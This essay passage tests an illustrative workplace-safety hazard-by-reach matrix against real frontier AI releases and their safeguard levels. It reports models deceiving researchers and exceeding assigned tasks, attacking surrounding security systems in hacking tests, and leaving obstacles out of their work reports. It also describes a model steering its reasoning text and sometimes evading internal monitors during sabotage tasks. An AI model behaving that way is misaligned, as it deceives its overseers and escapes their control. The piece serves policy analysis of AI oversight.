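A group E for AI would also need a narrow definition. If it included every leading model, the matrix would give the same result for all of them, as it did for the Korean workplaces in Shin and Byeon's study. Their developers would learn only that they needed a specialist, and there are not many specialists. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, had just spent 11 weeks studying how a single company uses AI in its research.

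## What happens when a hazard-by-reach matrix is tried on real AI systems?

The matrix below is an illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. Its rows are OpenAI's published hazard ratings, and its columns are levels of reach, based on the kind of access people have. The numbers are levels of safeguard.

| Hazard rating | Internal use | Vetted users | Public, hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
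| Below High | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each level includes the ones before it:

- Level 1: the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and sets rules for its use.
- Level 2: the developer runs filters and live monitoring that can stop a conversation or task.
- Level 3: the developer isolates the model, or blocks its most dangerous functions for everyone except vetted users.
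- Level 4: the developer waits until outside specialists have examined the model and agreed to the safeguards.

The rule imitates HSE's formula. With rows numbered 1 to 3 and columns 1 to 4, the level is row + column − 2, with results below 1 raised to 1 and results above 4 lowered to 4. HSE's sum follows from concentrations in air, but adding row and column here is an assumption, because nothing shows that opening a model to the public adds as much danger as a rise from High to Critical.

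A model with several ratings goes in the row for its highest rating, just as the most severe H-statement decides a substance's hazard group. The rating must describe the model without its safeguards, since the matrix would otherwise count them twice.

In cybersecurity, a model rated High can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of flaws that attackers could use. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

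### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI released the model to the public as a hosted service in September, so the matrix gives level 4.

OpenAI's safeguards came close to that. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added filters and live monitoring, and limited advanced cyber work to vetted users. Four outside companies tried to get around the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's leadership decided to release the model on the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group. No outside specialist had to agree, so this is level 3 with extra testing. A High model with the same reach would need only level 3, so the hazard rating makes the difference here.

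OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, and that defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Limiting access to vetted users lowers the matrix's result to level 3, which matches what OpenAI did.

The lower level therefore applies to the more dangerous version. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack, with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the arrangement makes sense if the vetting works. But OpenAI's list of threats includes the theft of trusted users' accounts, which would give the thief access to the more dangerous version.

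### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic offers a single model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

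Anthropic doesn't use OpenAI's ratings, so someone would have to translate its assessment into them before using the matrix. If the model counts as High, Fable needs level 3 and Mythos needs level 2. If it counts as Critical, Fable needs level 4 and Mythos needs level 3. Either way, Fable, the public version, needs the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic arranged. The difference in levels comes entirely from reach, because both versions use the same underlying model.

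One safeguard on the previous pair doesn't fit the matrix well. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not complete them. In COSHH terms, this is substitution, the option employers must consider first, applied to one request at a time. It lowers the hazard without changing the reach.

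Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) compares with OpenAI's November models. Whether Fable 5.2 also has a restricted version is unconfirmed.

### An open-weight model

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It rated the model below High, even after staff retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The matrix puts the model at level 3, entirely because it falls in the open-weights column.

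OpenAI could not have complied, because level 3 includes live monitoring, which is impossible on other people's computers. Subtracting 3 in the formula, as HSE does, would lower the result to level 2, which has the same problem. Read literally, the matrix would prevent anyone from publishing the weights of even a harmless model.

OpenAI's retraining test was more useful than the matrix for deciding whether to publish the model, because it showed what other people might retrain the model to do.

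gpt-oss-120b is an old model by now, and a leading open-weight model from another company would have no rating from OpenAI. The matrix would give it level 3 or 4, depending on a rating that somebody still had to assign.

### The model behind most ChatGPT use

The model that handles most ChatGPT conversations is unconfirmed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, but not the free plan, as having GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from launch.

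If the main model resembles GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released in September, it is High and needs level 3. OpenAI's safeguards for those two include filters and limiting some cyber assistance to vetted users, which roughly matches level 3. If the main model is GPT-6.2 Sol, it is Critical and needs level 4.

The matrix shows a change that users could easily miss. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol as High on 22 September and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical on 17 November. Sol was still the cheaper model for everyday work, but a public release now needed a higher level of safeguard. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cyber requests and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate research.

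The ratings are less useful for the harms most likely to matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's framework has no rating for bias, so a political slant in everyday answers would not change ChatGPT's row in the matrix.

### Three Astras in one cell

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

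GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both needed level 4, and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed it too if that model was Critical like the other two. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which neither axis of the matrix measures. HSE can use a solvent's boiling point and temperature to predict how it will evaporate, so it didn't need a separate input for behaviour.

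The matrix may also put models in the wrong order because it doesn't account for behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, attempted such an attack in 59.6% of cases when running without the usual cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical, never attempted one. The matrix still requires a higher level for Astra in every column except open weights, where both models are at the maximum.

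Astra could still do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved, so the higher level may be right. Its clean record also calls for some caution, because in a separate test on ordinary coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that OpenAI had solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had given a similar fault as a reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, although the fault in the GPT-6.2 models may have been less severe.

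### High hazard, internal use

When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model moved from the public column to the internal one, and its level fell from 4 to 2. The lower level is falsely reassuring, because a model that exceeds its authority may be especially dangerous inside the company, where it can have access to valuable code and powerful computers.

OpenAI's rules for using Astra internally are stricter than level 2. The company encrypts saved copies of the model, isolates higher-risk work from the internet and other internal networks, and monitors all use with tools. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before more employees can use it as a coding agent.

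Monitoring alone would be a weak safeguard for Astra. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When OpenAI told the models to follow an arbitrary instruction in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

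The cell for High and internal use is worse because it requires only level 1. GPT-5.6 Sol was in that cell when it played a small part in the Hugging Face break-in. The matrix would have allowed the test without monitoring or isolation.

Setting a minimum level for each row, 2 for High models and 3 for Critical models, would fix both cells without changing any others, and would bring the matrix closer to OpenAI's current practice. The alternative is to treat Critical like hazard group E and require level 4 everywhere, but then Critical models would need the same level for a few vetted testers as for the general public.

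The public column has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an agent. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on tasks by email or text message. Dots use the same model as ordinary Astra, with the same rating, so the matrix puts both at the same level.

OpenAI nevertheless ran extra tests. In one, it sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but a scheme that graded access by tools would have called for such tests without anyone having to think of them.

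### Counting users instead

The same formula could also be used with columns based on the number of users: fewer than 10,000, up to 1 million, up to 100 million, and more than 100 million.

The user numbers in this table are assumptions, because developers rarely publish figures for individual models. Placing the main ChatGPT model in the last band is a fairly safe assumption, since ChatGPT's search function alone has 159 million monthly users in the EU.

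| Release | Assumed users | Level by access | Level by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | 1 to 100 million | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber work | Under 10,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, if High | 1 to 100 million | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, if High | Under 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Unknown | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Main ChatGPT model, if High | Over 100 million | 3 | 4 |
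| GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned | 1 to 100 million | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, internal only | Under 10,000 | 2 | 2 |

Three answers change, and the answer for gpt-oss-120b becomes uncertain. The main ChatGPT model now needs outside specialists, while Mythos 5.1 needs only rules and refusal training, even though Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because it has fewer safeguards. This order is backwards for cyberattacks. It would be reasonable for political bias, but only if the rows measured bias.

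An open-weight model would start at a low level on release day, when few people had downloaded it, and move up as it spread, by which time the developer could no longer withdraw it.

Counting users works better than the access columns for a gradual release of a hosted model, because the access columns treat the whole public release as one step. A Critical model would need level 2 with 5,000 accounts, level 3 at 10,000 and level 4 at a million, so the developer would know in advance when to have each safeguard ready.

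The level for Mythos also depends on where the first band ends. If Mythos has 5,000 users, lowering that boundary from 10,000 users to 1,000 would raise its level from 1 to 2, and there is no evidence for preferring either boundary.

### Who checked the ratings?

In most cells, an error of one row changes the answer by one level, and developers assign the ratings themselves.

OpenAI's own experts watched GPT-6 Astra break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both well protected. Outside tests also suggest that Astra is very capable, but they don't fully confirm that it is Critical. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

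UK AISI tested Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error placed both models further inside the network than the institute intended, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

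If Astra is really only High, OpenAI has been too cautious, and the public version needed level 3. The company seems to have accepted that possibility. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it strengthened its controls before settling the question.

Ratings that keep a model in a lower row deserve more scrutiny. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical based on its own automated cyber tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement. That rating is plausible, since on a set of recently disclosed flaws GPT-6 Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is Critical, later reached 50.5%. But the definition of Critical has no numerical threshold, so OpenAI decides where between 5.5% and 31.5% to draw the line.

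The matrix also does not show a rise in the AI self-improvement rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High, partly because it solved only 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which was under OpenAI's threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra then reached High, but the matrix level stayed the same because the Critical rating for cybersecurity already determines the row.
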